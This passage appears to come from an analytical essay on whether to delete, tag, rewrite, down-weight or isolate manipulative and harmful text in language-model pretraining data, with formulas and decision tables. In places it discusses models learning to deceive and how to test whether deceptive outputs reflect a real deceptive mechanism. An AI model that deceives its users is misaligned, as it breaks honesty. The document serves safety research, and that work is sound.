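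It is unclear how well masking would work for manipulation. "Catheter" is a medical word almost anywhere, but no single word in "think what this will do to your mother" is manipulative. Masking could work for a guilt trip or a false deadline, which usually fits in a sentence or two. It would probably miss a long letter that slowly turns someone against her friends, because each sentence might look harmless.

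### Rewriting, tagging and adding context

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reused harmful text instead of just deleting it. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm, then had a language model rewrite unsafe pages as safer explanations, such as classroom lessons or podcasts, which produced over 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone asks for help with fraud, deception or another harm and an assistant refuses and explains why.

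They also inserted a tag into harmful passages to mark them as potentially unsafe. The model learns to predict the tag along with the text. When it later writes an answer, a search method called SafeBeam compares possible continuations and favours those least likely to lead to the tag.

The resulting model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 8.4% of attempted attacks, compared with 38.8% for ordinary training. Scores on general tests didn't fall, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The 8.4% figure is for all the methods combined, so it doesn't show how much any one contributed. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), reports that introducing these methods midway through pretraining gave the safest results with ordinary generation, while starting at the beginning was best with SafeBeam.

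A weak classifier can do harm even when flagged pages are rewritten instead of deleted, because an honest page flagged by mistake could lose facts and gain errors. Maini and colleagues give the example of a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, rewritten as a conversation between a child and a parent. The printed excerpt of the rewrite omits the place and the year, and adds that the victims were hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't mention.

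Another problem with Clarke's proposal to rewrite deceptive text as honest text is that the rewriting model may lack the facts it needs. A model given "only 3 left" has no stock count, so it can delete the claim or invent a number, but it can't correct it. Rewriting would also damage the thriller, because its plot depends on the phishing email being deceptive.

Tagging does less damage because the original words stay in the corpus. Li and colleagues compared their own method with two earlier tagging methods. Putting a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before toxic text, and later asking for a non-toxic post, gave a toxicity score of 19.0 on ToxiGen prompts, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on clean text. On the second set of prompts, the method hardly helped (30.1 against 31.2).

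False alarms still do harm. If the classifier tags 40% of product pages as manipulative, a model that avoids the tag may be less likely to write product pages. But the model was at least trained on them, and the developer can stop using the tag without retraining.

A longer note could avoid some of these mistakes by describing only what a labeller knows. A note before the shop page could read: "This page mentions low stock, which encourages people to buy quickly. The claim may or may not be true." This is correct for both the honest shop and the dishonest one, so the classifier doesn't have to tell them apart. For a campaign speech, the note could give the speaker, date and office sought. This seems promising for text that no classifier can sort. It needs testing, though, because putting the same note on millions of pages might only teach the model to write the note.

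### Lowering a document's weight

A developer can also keep flagged pages but make them count for less in training. If each has a weight of 0.2, its effect on the model is about a fifth of an ordinary page's. There doesn't seem to be a direct test of this for harmful text, but the nearest evidence is from Li and colleagues, whose results changed gradually with the amount of 4chan text. After training on pairs of answers, toxicity on ToxiGen prompts fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 33.9 with 5% and 27.5 with 10%. The best amount of bad text may therefore be more than zero, but their results don't show what it is for manipulative text.

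Suppose the filter has recall r and false positive rate f, and gives every flagged page a weight of w. Then:

target text remaining = 1 − r(1 − w)

harmless text lost = f(1 − w)

If a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, giving flagged documents a weight of 0.2 instead of deleting them reduces the loss of harmless text from 5% to 4%, but raises the remaining target text from 10% to 28%. Both the benefit and the damage shrink by a fifth, so a fixed weight doesn't make a weak classifier any better at choosing what to remove.

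Down-weighting flagged pages instead of deleting them keeps small categories from almost disappearing. If the filter flags 80% of pages that warn about controlling partners, deletion leaves 20% of them. If flagged pages instead get a weight of 0.2, the category keeps 36% of its original influence, and the model still trains on every page. Varying the weight with the classifier's score would help more, provided that higher scores mean a higher chance of manipulation.

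Down-weighting documents makes more sense for limiting a style than a skill. A model trained on fewer guilt trips may write fewer, but it could still learn a technique from a manual that appears only a few times in training.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted text. Flagged documents change only the reserved parameters. Clearly harmless documents train the rest of the model while the reserved part is switched off, and uncertain documents train the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

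They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. Ordinary filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a little of the Spanish text. The new method lost its effect more slowly, because the unlabeled Spanish stories still mostly changed the reserved part of the model. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the new method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but the model needed about 6% more computation to learn the rest.

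This is the clearest case of a method that tolerates missed target text better than deletion does. It also lets a developer leave doubtful pages unlabelled. But if the classifier confidently flags a harmless page, most of what the model learns from it is still lost, because that knowledge goes into the part of the model that the developer removes.

Spanish and biology each have a distinctive vocabulary, so a model can easily store them separately. Manipulation may be harder to separate from ordinary persuasion. If the two could be separated, a developer could release a model without its knowledge of manipulation and keep the complete one for detecting scams.

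*DETER* (2026) explores another use for text that a filter would exclude, which is to train the model so that the unwanted ability is harder to restore by fine-tuning.

### Removing only manuals and known frauds

The simplest alternative is to delete less, removing only guides to fraud or abuse, templates of known phishing emails, and sites that investigators have already identified as fraudulent. The filter can find these sites by comparing web addresses with a list, so it needs no classifier for them. If the list is accurate and recent, this method will rarely remove an honest page, but a scammer can move to a new address, and an honest business may later buy the old one.

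The main weakness of blocking sites is recall, because text spreads to other sites, as the Chinese government's scripted news did. *Position* also warns that anyone who filters a public corpus can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing, so a published corpus should come with the list of blocked sites.

A source with a bad reputation isn't always a good target for removal. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) suggests that models may have learned to deceive partly from documents in a corporate fraud case, which make up about 0.16% of the Pile, a public corpus. These documents appear to be the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The suggested link to deception is untested, and most of the emails are ordinary office correspondence. Deleting them would be easy, but there is little reason to expect it to make a model more honest.

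### Choosing an action

The choice depends on how often the classifier is right and how much damage the action does when it is wrong. Let p be the filter's precision and, as before, let k be the number of harmless pages the developer would give up to remove one target page. An action also has a benefit b on target pages and a cost c on harmless ones, both measured as fractions of what deletion would do. Then:

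average gain per flagged page = pkb − (1 − p)c

Deletion has b = c = 1, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1/(1 + k), as before. Lowering a document's weight to 0.2 gives b = c = 0.8, which leaves that threshold unchanged. An alternative to deletion can work with a weaker classifier only if it reduces the damage by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit.

Suppose tagging gives half the benefit of deletion and does a tenth of the damage. These values are guesses, but they show how the choice between the two changes with precision. The table uses k = 1 and three precision levels from the earlier example, in which 1% of the corpus was target text.

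| False positive rate | Precision | Gain from deletion | Gain from tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| 0.5% | 65% | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| 0.1% | 90% | +0.80 | +0.44 |

With these values, the developer should leave flagged pages alone if the filter's precision is below about 17%, tag them if it is between 17% and 64%, and delete them if it is above 64%. The values are guesses, which the developer could replace with measurements from small training runs.

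A developer could then proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether the aim is to remove know-how or to make the model less inclined to manipulate. For know-how, target manuals. For inclination, target text that manipulates its own reader, and add examples of AI systems choosing honesty.
2. Keep any kind of page that a labeller can't classify without outside facts, whatever score the classifier gives it.
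3. For everything else, measure precision separately for each format, using text that has already passed the quality filter.
4. Put those figures into the formula and choose the action with the largest gain. If no action has a positive gain, keep the text.
5. Train two small models, one with the chosen action and one without. Compare how often they manipulate, how well they recognise manipulation and how easily later tuning corrects them.

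The last test needs care because models can produce deceptive-looking answers without the mechanism people assume is behind them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) showed this with guessing games and simulated stock trading. A useful check is to change what the listener already knows. If the model is still more likely to give a false statement than a true one when the falsehood can't mislead anyone, it may have another cause.

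The table applies the procedure to the eight passages, using the narrowed technique rule. The actions are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Passage | Is it a target? | Can a classifier tell? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Yes | Usually, with known templates or web addresses | Delete most copies, but keep some with a note explaining the scam |
| Same email in a thriller | No | Probably, if it sees the story | Keep. If errors remain common, mask the email instead of deleting the book |
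| "Only 3 left" | Only if scarcity is on the list | It can find the phrase, but not check the stock | Leave scarcity off the list and keep the page, perhaps with a neutral note |
| Campaign speech | Only if appeals to fear are on the list | It can find the appeal, but not judge the danger | Keep, with the speaker and date |
| House seller's bluff | Only if rival offers are on the list | No, an honest message can be identical | Keep |
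| Propaganda leaflet in a history book | No | Probably, if the historian's commentary is close by | Keep, and score the leaflet together with the commentary |
| Textbook chapter on anchoring | No, unless it gives advice on using it | Often | Keep |
| Guide to controlling a partner | Yes | Probably, but such guides are very rare | Delete after a second check |

The guide shows why the definition alone can't determine what to do with a document. Manuals are so rare that, in the earlier calculation, a filter for them with a false positive rate of 0.5% had a precision of only 5%. At that precision, deletion would do more harm than good even if the developer were willing to lose nine harmless pages to remove one manual. A false positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision enough to make deletion worthwhile. Many of the pages deleted by mistake could be warnings for victims, so a person or a stronger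 model should read the flagged pages first. At a precision of 5%, they would read about 20 pages for each manual found.
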